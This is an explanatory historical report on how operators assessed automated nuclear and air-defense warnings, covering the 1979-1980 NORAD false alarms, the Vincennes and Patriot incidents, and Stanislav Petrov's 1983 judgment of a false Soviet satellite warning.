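# How operators judge automated attack warnings within minutes in nuclear and air-defense crises

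## How attack warnings work and the two ways to get them wrong

In September 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to judge a satellite warning of five American missiles, and he correctly reported it as false. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. The crew also had minutes to judge the approaching aircraft, and they mistook it for an attacker even though the ship's own radar correctly showed it climbing.

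Attack warning means detecting a possible attack, working out whether it is real and telling the people who can respond. Machines do most of the detecting. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current American missile-warning systems as semi-automated, meaning that software detects and tracks possible launches and human operators interpret its reports. The operators must do this within a decision window, the time between a warning and the last moment when a response is possible. For an intercontinental missile, the window is less than half an hour. For an aircraft already close to a ship, it may be three or four minutes.

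### From satellite to head of state

The American nuclear warning system is the best documented. Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a rocket motor within minutes of liftoff, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile through the middle of its flight.

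Besides adding detail, the radars provide a second source of evidence that does not share the infrared sensors' faults. Glare that looks like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor produces no radar echo. The American military calls this "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains as the use of two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. The check takes time because a missile has to fly into a radar's view. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives the expected order: satellites detect missiles shortly after launch, coastal radars detect those fired from submarines within minutes, and northern radars detect those fired from Soviet territory several minutes later.

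Software raises an alert when the data meet preset criteria, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. In the American system, at least two independent sensor systems must detect the threat before an alert goes to the command centers, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. People may start conferring earlier. Under the 1980 procedure, ambiguous data were enough to start a conference call. The officer in charge at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, contacted the sensor sites directly while the Pentagon's command center opened the call, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

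Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference:

- A missile display conference joined the duty officers at the main command posts. It ended when NORAD's commander judged that the data showed a threat to North America or showed none.
- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to help forces survive.
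- A missile attack conference added the president. Up to October 1980, when the senators reported, nobody had ever convened one.

The middle level, the threat assessment conference, was used in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training. The projected impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A declassified report held by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes government documents, records that the conference began at 21:32 and ended five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. The sensors had detected real missiles, and the officers had to determine where they were going.

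If an attack still looked real, the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and military leaders, who would describe the attack and the options. The president would choose, prove his identity with a personal code and send the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, he needs nobody's agreement. It estimates that a missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast perhaps half as long.

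Most of that time passes before the president hears anything. Some analysts estimate that he would have less than 10 minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, estimates two or three minutes at best if American land-based missiles are to launch before the incoming ones hit. The launch also takes time. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. In a 15-minute submarine attack, that would leave eight minutes to detect the attack, check the warning, confer and decide.

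These figures assume launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. The Pentagon calls this "launch under attack". Early radars gave about 15 minutes' notice. The satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30, which made the idea more practical, and it entered American war plans under presidents Carter and Reagan. Supporters argue that missiles in fixed silos will be lost if they are not launched. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, responds that even if all 450 American land-based missiles were lost, many hundreds of warheads would remain on submarines, so the option adds risk without adding deterrence. Defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Both sides accept that the United States could retaliate later,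 but they disagree about whether a president with the option to launch promptly, and only a few minutes to decide, would hold back.

### From radar contact to permission to fire

Air defense follows a similar sequence with fewer people. A radar detects an object, and the combat system opens a track, a numbered record of the object's position, speed and height. On a warship, this happens in the combat information center, where the crew gathers sensor data and prepares decisions to fire.

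The crew then has to identify the object. The usual first step is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. *Combat Identification Systems* (1995), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, classes IFF as a question-and-answer system. Its weakness is that it relies on an answer. A correct military code is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is poor evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is also silent. Airliners carry transponders that answer one of the same queries, but a civil code cannot prove that the aircraft sending it is civil.

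So crews draw on other evidence. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine, distinguishes positive identification, based on evidence such as IFF, sight or point of origin, from procedural identification, based on behavior. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed route and height counts as friendly. One that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. The crew uses this evidence to classify the track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Some systems can classify tracks automatically, including Patriot batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system, such as the Vincennes. According to the doctrine, this saves time in a crowded sky but can also lead to attacks on friends and civilians, or protect an enemy by mistake.

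If time allows, the crew warns the aircraft by radio and watches for a reply or a turn. This check has the same flaw as IFF, because a pilot who does not answer may not have heard the warning.

Permission to fire is separate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into steps: authority to identify a track, authority to commit a weapon (to aim it, or to send a fighter to intercept) and authority to engage. A unit that holds all of these must still decide separately whether to fire. Senior commanders may reserve the authority to engage for themselves to prevent subordinates from escalating. But a unit commander always retains the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. That exception matters a great deal in practice because crews may have little time. An aircraft approaching at 450 knots covers seven and a half nautical miles a minute,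 so a crew that first sees it 45 nautical miles out has six minutes for the whole sequence.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A false alarm warns of an attack that is not happening or identifies a harmless object as hostile. A missed attack is a real attack that people dismiss or notice too late. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction in which Strategic Command defined its own versions of both errors. A "false report" is a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria. A "mission failure" is an operator's failure to release a valid report.

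False alarms can come from natural phenomena or equipment faults. Aurora and solar glare can resemble a launch. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD officials told the senators in 1980 that a computer or communications fault might send out false information two or three times a year.

Without better evidence, designers of a warning system can adjust only how much evidence is enough to trigger a warning. If a satellite reports every heat source above a certain brightness, lowering that threshold catches fainter launches but also more glare. Raising it excludes the glare along with some of the launches. According to the 2011 instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but can never reach zero.

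Commanders deliberately adjust the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. For short-range missiles aimed at troops, the instruction allows more false reports so that warnings go out faster. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release such a report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply similar reasoning to mass air raids, in which a commander may have to accept less certain identification and more friendly fire so that no attacker gets through.

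Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, observed that fear of friendly fire was the main obstacle to using fighters and air-defense missiles in the same area, and that reliable identification could make new tactics possible. Adding an independent channel also helps, by an amount that can be calculated.

The arithmetic depends on the base rate: how often the event warned of happens, before the present warning is considered. Call it $b$. Let $h$ be the chance that a real attack sets off the warning, and $f$ the chance of a warning when there is no attack. Then the probability that a given warning is true is

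$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In an invented example, an attack comes on one night in a million, and a warning system catches 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one quiet night in a thousand. A warning from this system is true only about one time in a thousand. If a second channel is just as accurate, has unrelated faults, and must agree with the first, the chance that a warning is true rises to about one half. However, the pair misses about 2% of real attacks, compared with 1% for the single channel. If the two channels share the same faults and always go wrong together, requiring them to agree does not make a warning any more likely to be true.

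The base rate also changes. If the chance of an attack on a given night rises to one in a thousand in a severe crisis, the same warning from a single channel is about as likely to be true as false. An officer can therefore reasonably believe it more readily in a crisis, although he may well misjudge how much the crisis has changed the odds.

Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 through June 1980 there were 3,703 routine missile display conferences and another 147, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four cases went on to a threat assessment conference. None of the warnings came from an attack, so duty officers had a lot of practice dismissing warnings but none confirming one. Their record alone cannot show whether they used good judgment or dismissed warnings out of habit, because an officer who rejected all 147 without looking would have had an equally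 good record.

### Accepting and rejecting a machine's output

The two errors are defined by how a decision turns out, so a different division is needed to tell whether the machine or the person was at fault.

| | Person accepts it | Person rejects or misreads it |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine's output is correct** | Both are right | The person introduces an error (Vincennes, 1988) |
| **Machine's output is wrong** | The machine's error passes through (Patriot batteries, 2003) | The person catches the error (Petrov, 1983) |

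Accepting a correct output is routine, and histories rarely mention it. The other three combinations all occur in well-known cases. Petrov rejected a wrong warning. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications and shot down friendly aircraft. The Vincennes crew had correct altitude data but misread it. If "override" means any case in which a person's judgment displaces a machine's output, it covers both Petrov's decision, the best outcome in the table, and the Vincennes crew's error, one of the worst. A count of overrides therefore doesn't measure whether human judgment helped.

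The same kind of human mistake can lead to either kind of error. An operator who rejects a correct missile warning misses an attack. On the Vincennes, the crew misread correct output that was evidence the aircraft was harmless, which produced a false alarm.

### Who decides

Petrov could not have launched anything. According to Chatham House, the British policy institute, he reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliation. A duty officer in such a chain decides what to pass on and how confidently to describe it. He influences his superiors because they see much of the situation through his report, but if he wrongly believes a warning, several people above him can still doubt it.

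The American system also separates assessing an attack from responding to it. Hart and Goldwater asked whether one command should do both and found nobody in favor. The argument against it was that the two tasks come at a moment of extreme tension and call for different kinds of thinking. The senators recommended keeping the tasks apart, though they admitted that there had been little or no formal study of this. Lower-level commanders can order some responses. The head of Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers, could send crews to their aircraft on an early warning, because bombers caught on the ground would be lost and they could still be called back after starting their engines.

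A ship's captain may have to judge what a track is, decide whether it threatens the ship and give the order to fire, alone and within a few minutes. Superiors may be on the radio, but the right of self-defense lets the captain act without waiting for them. If the captain misreads the track, there may be nobody further along the chain to catch the mistake.

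## False missile warnings at the US command center, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack on North America. The attack was part of a test of new warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD had planned to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated attack reached the live display instead, and NORAD's computers automatically forwarded it, as they would a real warning, to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

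The fullest account from the time is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, wrote the explanation for President Carter. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent Brzezinski a short summary to sign and forward with Brown's explanation.

### The first eight minutes

Brown's account and a brief chronology, the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, together give this sequence:

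- At the first alarm, NORAD's staff could not tell that the attack was simulated, and they began the checks for a mass raid. The duty officer at the Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference.
- Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute.
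- The test data ran into the live system for three minutes.
- In under six minutes, the conference judged the warning false.
- At eight minutes, NORAD declared itself confident that no attack was under way.

The display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the warning satellites, which were working normally, provided no data that matched those launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles.

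The officers knew that the radars were running, so the fact that they detected nothing was close to proof that no attack this large was under way. Even a radar that picked up each missile only one time in ten would miss all 200 less than once in a billion such attacks, provided its misses were unrelated. The same radar would miss a single missile nine times in ten, so detecting nothing would be almost no evidence against a one-missile attack.

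A later National Security Archive headline probably omits a "no" where it says that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, NORAD took eight minutes to decide that there was no attack. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). If NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way, it should also have convened a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president, but Brown reported that officers had thought one unnecessary. The headline's missile count is compatible with Brown's 200 if his figure covered only the submarine-launched part of a larger simulated attack.

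Brown's figure and the Foundation's differ by about two minutes. The conference may have reached its view before NORAD issued its own assessment, or the two accounts may measure the time from different moments.

### What the November alarm set in motion

NORAD launched ten fighters. President Carter's airborne command post, a large jet from which he could direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base without him or Secretary of Defense Harold Brown. Brown listed these launches among the matters that needed correcting. He also told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force.

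Wright gives a more alarming version, in which missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had a reason to give a calm account, but his version is more credible because he was writing to the president within two weeks of the event and had access to the commands involved. Bomber crews did go to their planes in June 1980, and later retellings may have merged the two incidents.

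According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately." Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that it was impossible to tell what had happened.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made a similar complaint in a message that US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance forwarded to Carter (Vance 1979). Brezhnev had read that nobody told the president or other senior officials about the alarm, and he objected that the world could reach "the brink of a precipice" without their knowledge. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the worry was reasonable. In a memo held by the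 National Security Archive, he asked whether a similar Soviet false alarm wouldn't concern Americans, and he noted that the procedure did not provide for telling the secretary of state even about an all-out attack.

The cause of the 1979 false warning is less clear than newspapers suggested when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. In a March 1980 letter held by the National Security Archive, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact failure. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of funds.

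### The faulty chip of June 1980

Seven months after the test scenario, a different part of the system failed, the link that carried NORAD's results to the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent filler messages over this link so that each post could see that the line was open. Hart and Goldwater explain that these messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the device that assembled the messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, which produced a correctly formatted report of a Soviet attack. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, and 0000 could become 2020.

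The fault first appeared on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody had time to react. On 3 June it returned at about 2:26 in the morning, Washington time, and lasted half an hour. Brown gave Carter a timed account in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and Hart and Goldwater add some details:

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
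|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. No other command center's display shows any. |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles. The duty officer opens a missile display conference. |
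| Shortly after | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles, all marked as having already landed. The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference. |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert. |

The displays disagreed because the chip also sent the 2s to different command posts at different times. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and never showed a false missile. NORAD's staff could not see what was being sent to the other command posts, so when Strategic Air Command telephoned to ask about the missiles, they could say only that they had no sign of any.

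The satellites and coastal radars sent data to the other posts both directly and through NORAD, which gave those posts a further check. Each post had two displays of any submarine attack, and the false missiles appeared on only one. The check was weaker for land-based missiles because the northern radars that would track them reported only to NORAD, leaving the satellites as the other posts' only direct source of evidence.

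Strategic Air Command did not wait for these comparisons. According to Brown's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), its bombers no longer flew constant airborne patrols, as they had in the 1950s and 1960s. They now waited on the ground, so their crews had to respond to any missile warning. Brown reported that the crews got their orders within the first two minutes and that the command centers recognized the data as false within two to three. The crews were therefore almost certain to get their orders before the command centers had judged the warning.

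The duty officer at the Pentagon convened the threat assessment conference partly to close the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening it automatically started other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post got ready to fly. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and according to the National Security Archive it stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post had meanwhile taxied into position at Andrews, but the senior watch officer told it to hold, according to a White House fact sheet in the National Security Archive.

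NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. A program that engineers had installed to catch the error failed to stop it. Bomber crews started their engines for the second time in four days, and Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end the alert. Otherwise the response was smaller. The command posts now had a permanently open telephone line to compare their displays, and NORAD immediately told the others that it had no confidence in the data. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) adds that officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference and that the president's airborne command post did not move.

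Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, but they were not certain of it. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The weakness that let one chip trigger a false attack warning was clear, however, and NORAD removed it. It gave the filler messages their own format, with no space for missile numbers, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending out. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from a message's contents that lets the receiving computer detect whether anything has changed on the way.

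### Dating the call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these false alarms appears in the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA. Gates heard it from Brzezinski. At three in the morning, Odom called Brzezinski to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski told him to call back with confirmation. Odom called back and put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

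The passage from Gates that the National Security Archive quotes does not date the call. The Archive's 2012 account placed it on 9 November 1979, and Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, does fit that incident. Almost everything else fits 3 June 1980 better. That alarm lasted from 2:26 a.m. to about three. Its false count rose first to 200 and then, some minutes later, by another 2,020, for a total close to Gates's 2,200. The November test data ran for only three minutes, and the conference dismissed the warning in under six, which left little time for three calls with pauses between them. Odom also certainly listened to the Pentagon's conference call of 3 June, because the National Security Archive quotes his comment on it: "I monitored the call last night – eerie".

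An earlier false alarm may have added to the confusion. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes being called at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 about a single missile. He told Brzezinski that the White House switchboard could have connected him and the president at once, so Brzezinski was not on that call.

The call therefore most likely took place in June 1980, and the detail about the tapes came from the November 1979 incident. No document from either date confirms that the call happened. If it did happen in June, Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president about an attack that, by Brown's account, the command centers had dismissed many minutes earlier. Their correct judgment would have been made quickly but passed on to him slowly.

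### Was the system vindicated?

In the November cover note, Brzezinski summarized Brown as concluding that the system had been "vindicated" because it had contained and corrected its errors. Brown's own phrase was "considerable reassurance". He argued that the error could not happen again, since nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. He also argued that people would catch errors before they spread dangerously.

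The first claim proved false in less than four months. On 5 March 1980, a radar's computer mistook a simulated target for a real one and reported it to NORAD. The next day, during another test, an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position, so test data again went out as real. The new precautions did not prevent these errors, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) shows that they helped limit the consequences. Before the second test, NORAD had briefed everyone involved and opened a voice line among them, and they recognized the mistake at once. No forces reacted on either day.

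In June, Brown told Carter that the new failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious. He still trusted the people involved, and he gave a stronger assurance than he had in November, saying there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

GAO (1981) found that NORAD's warning computer system fell short of what the growing warning mission required, and blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers. In testimony to Congress, GAO added that the Air Force had accepted the system in September 1979 despite known deficiencies, two months before the test scenario caused a false warning. Hart and Goldwater had laid much of the blame on federal purchasing rules, under which an upgrade took five to seven years, and they wanted warning computers exempted. GAO disagreed, finding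 that the rules had nothing to do with NORAD's computer problems, which came from bad planning and from forcing the users' needs to fit a particular type of machine. If GAO was right, an exemption would have sped up purchases without making the computers more suitable. In 1985, GAO reported that the system still relied on incompatible computers and that false events continued.

The official counts of false warnings are also incomplete. In 1979, duty officers held 78 conferences on detections that might threaten North America, or between six and seven a month. In the first half of 1980 they held 69, more than eleven a month. Routine conferences rose even faster, from 1,544 in all of 1979 to 2,159 in the first six months of 1980. But the routine figures cover only what the sensors picked up and changes to the sensors. Both the November and the June alarms came from false data created by NORAD's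 own computers and communications. NORAD kept no record of such errors until the June failures, so its estimate of two or three a year came from memory.

The four warnings that led to threat assessment conferences in those 18 months were the November and June alarms, the false missile of 3 October and the Soviet training launch of March 1980. In March, the bombers' readiness changed two minutes before the conference began. All four conferences correctly concluded that there was no attack. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officials still drew the wrong lesson from this record, because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the command system had design problems. He points out that the same false alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a period of serious tension. If the March launch had happened while the chip was failing,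 for example, the satellites would have shown real launches, and the officers would have lost their clearest reason to doubt the warning.

The White House did not pursue such questions. When an aide proposed a study of accidental nuclear war in July 1980, Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, argued against it, partly because it could start debates about weaknesses in command and communications that "we cannot win". His objection is hard to reconcile with the idea that the system had been vindicated. Brown's claim about people was true in every case, but each time they corrected a machine that he had said was fixed or that auditors had called unfit.

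### Individual doubt and the second sensor

In November 1979, NORAD's staff could not tell from the display that the attack was false. They found out by comparing it with satellites and radars that did not depend on the faulty computer. Most of the credit therefore belongs to the system's design, which gave the officers other sensors to check. Stanislav Petrov had no radar confirmation to consult in 1983.

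In June 1980 the officers had more evidence to judge by than in November 1979. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why the officers rejected the data: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Only the first reason is the two-sensor check. The second depended on officers knowing what an attack should look like, and the third on their talking to each other. The data were also absurd in a way that the November simulation was not, because the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having landed.

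The least famous of these false warnings, on 3 October 1979, depended most on judgment. One of three West Coast radars reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom heard NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have opened a higher-level call with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

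Here the written procedure called for escalation on one sensor's report, but a person chose to wait for a second sensor. This was reasonable but riskier than dismissing 200 missiles that no radar could detect. If the missile had been real, waiting would have used up most of the time available for a decision. Officers could also judge a warning by the order in which sensors should respond. In June 1978, a radar reported a threat. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had looked very unlikely from the beginning because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence. NORAD traced the report to a computer error within seven minutes.

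After June 1980, the Air Force made some of this judgment a rule. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first. This made needless alerts less likely but left the bombers less time to escape.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers involved on 3 June could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. They described an "air of confusion" that day after the officers had already decided that the data were false. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored.

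## The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system itself produced false reports of missile launches, unlike in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The warning reached Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov before any Soviet radar could have detected a missile.

Petrov, an engineer, commanded the night shift at Serpukhov-15, the secret control center south of Moscow for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time adjusting the warning software and regularly worked 12-hour shifts in the control room. According to Chatham House, he was covering for a sick colleague that night.

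### The night at Serpukhov-15

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red letters. The computer rated the report as highly reliable. Within minutes the system had reported five launches in all, and a new warning read "MISSILE ATTACK". *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) gives this account, drawing on a book by the journalist David Hoffman.

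Petrov sat on a mezzanine above a control room the size of a gymnasium, where 80 technicians and 40 officers worked. In a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, he recalled that they jumped up and looked at him, and that he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work. Under the emergency protocol, which he had written himself, he was supposed to tell his superiors at once that the country was under attack.

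Petrov first tried to check the warning. Chatham House reports that readings from other satellites matched it and that poor weather prevented a visual check. He then telephoned his superiors and told them in a firm voice that it was a false alarm. But in 2004 he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and in a 2015 Associated Press interview, published in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, he put his confidence at "50/50".

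Some accounts suggest that Petrov told nobody about the computer's warning. According to an obituary carried by WGBH, he did not send it to his superiors, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says that he "took no action". Both are probably loose ways of saying that he never confirmed an attack, since Petrov himself described holding the intercom in one hand and the telephone to his superiors in the other.

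Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors. Forden and colleagues thought it possible that the computer had sent the warnings straight to the General Staff, because Petrov's account suggested that its officers were calling him for information. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces and one of those colleagues, later told Korducki that any launch alert moved up the chain automatically. If so, Petrov was giving his superiors an opinion on an alarm they had already received.

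The staff spent about 15 seconds in shock, and Petrov judged the report false less than five minutes after the alert began. These details come from a *Washington Post* interview that *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* adds to its reprint of the same article, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001). Petrov then had to wait, and he told the BBC in 2013 that 23 minutes passed before he knew that nothing had happened.

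### How sunlight resembled a launch

The satellite system was called Oko ("eye"). *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains how it worked. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day in a long, narrow orbit, at altitudes from about 600 to almost 40,000 kilometers. Near the top of this orbit, it moved slowly and viewed the American missile fields across the Arctic at a very shallow angle, so a rising missile would appear against black space just beyond the edge of the Earth. Oko's sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against space, but not against the Earth's surface.

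The method worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the missile when its motor burned out. Each satellite met that condition for about six hours a day, so a continuous watch required at least four. The Soviet Union accepted these limits partly because it lacked the more advanced sensors that American satellites used to look straight down, and partly because it wanted to detect only missiles launched from American territory. A satellite stationed where it could look down on the United States would have been out of range of any ground station on Soviet soil.

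The shallow angle also helped protect against false alarms from sunlight, because light reflected from clouds had to pass through a great deal of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of the infrared. Forden and colleagues think that this protection failed on 26 September. By their reconstruction, the satellite Cosmos 1382, the missile field around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line when the siren went off. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the sun could be positioned so that high clouds over Montana acted as mirrors and sent a concentrated reflection to the satellite. There was also less air above these high clouds to absorb the infrared. The computer counted more launches as more clouds caught the light.

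The three describe the cloud explanation as a guess. Podvig adds that later explanations blamed software that mishandled reflected sunlight. The two explanations are compatible, since the software should have rejected sunlight that clouds reflected into the sensor.

If the reconstruction is right, the five launch reports had a common cause, so together they were hardly stronger evidence of an attack than the first report alone.

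The matching readings from other satellites are harder to explain. Podvig's list of launches and failures implies that seven Oko satellites were working that night. The designers had arranged the orbits so that several satellites could watch the same area, partly to keep sunlight from blinding all of them at once. A mirror-like reflection that depends on exact alignment should not reach two satellites in different places. Either the readings that Petrov checked did not come from separate views, or the fault was broader than a single chance alignment.

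The Soviet Union's later fix is consistent with sunlight having caused the false alarm. In 1984 it placed an Oko satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, where it could watch the same missile fields continuously from another direction. The satellite used the same kind of sensor, so it was a less independent check than radar, but sunlight was unlikely to cause false detections from both directions at once.

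### Testing Petrov's reasons

Petrov explained his decision in interviews that began about 16 years after the event, and each reporter printed a different selection of what he said. From the start, he cited the small number of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told the *Washington Post* in 1999 (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). He gave the same reason in 2004.

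Petrov's training had taught him to expect a massive strike. This was reasonable, because an American first strike would have had to destroy most of the Soviet missile force to prevent retaliation, and five missiles could not do that. But the five could have been a limited strike, an accidental launch, or the first of several hundred. Oko reported launches one at a time, so nobody in the control room could know that the count would stop at five. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), Petrov already suspected a false alarm when the count was one. The earlier he made up his mind, the less he could have relied on the number of missiles.

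Soviet leaders in 1983 also feared one kind of small attack, a "decapitating" strike to kill the leadership before it could respond. Five missiles might have been enough for that, but missiles from Montana would have been a poor choice because they would take about half an hour to arrive and would launch within Oko's view. The Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to deploy in Europe were much closer, and Oko did not watch for them.

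Another weakness of the argument from numbers is that a false warning can show many missiles. If the clouds had produced 200 reflections, Petrov would have lost his best reason for doubting the warning. NORAD's officers saw a warning of more than 200 missiles in 1979, but they could still check it against working radars.

Petrov's statement that he distrusted Oko also dates from the 1999 interview, and the system's record justified his distrust. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days, according to Podvig. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military put Oko on combat duty in 1982, while it still had problems.

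But a satellite that breaks down is likely to miss an attack rather than cause a false alarm, so Petrov's knowledge of the software was more relevant. Chatham House reports that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. Even well-founded distrust of the system applies equally to true and false warnings. It could justify asking for more evidence, but not firmly reporting that the alarm was false.

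One of Petrov's clues pointed to a fault in this particular warning. The console showed a reliability level of 3, the highest, and according to Chatham House this began to make him suspicious, because the system should not have been able to give its highest rating under those conditions. He didn't have to guess what Washington would do to see this, but he did have to be an engineer, since a less expert officer would have read the same rating as confirmation of an attack.

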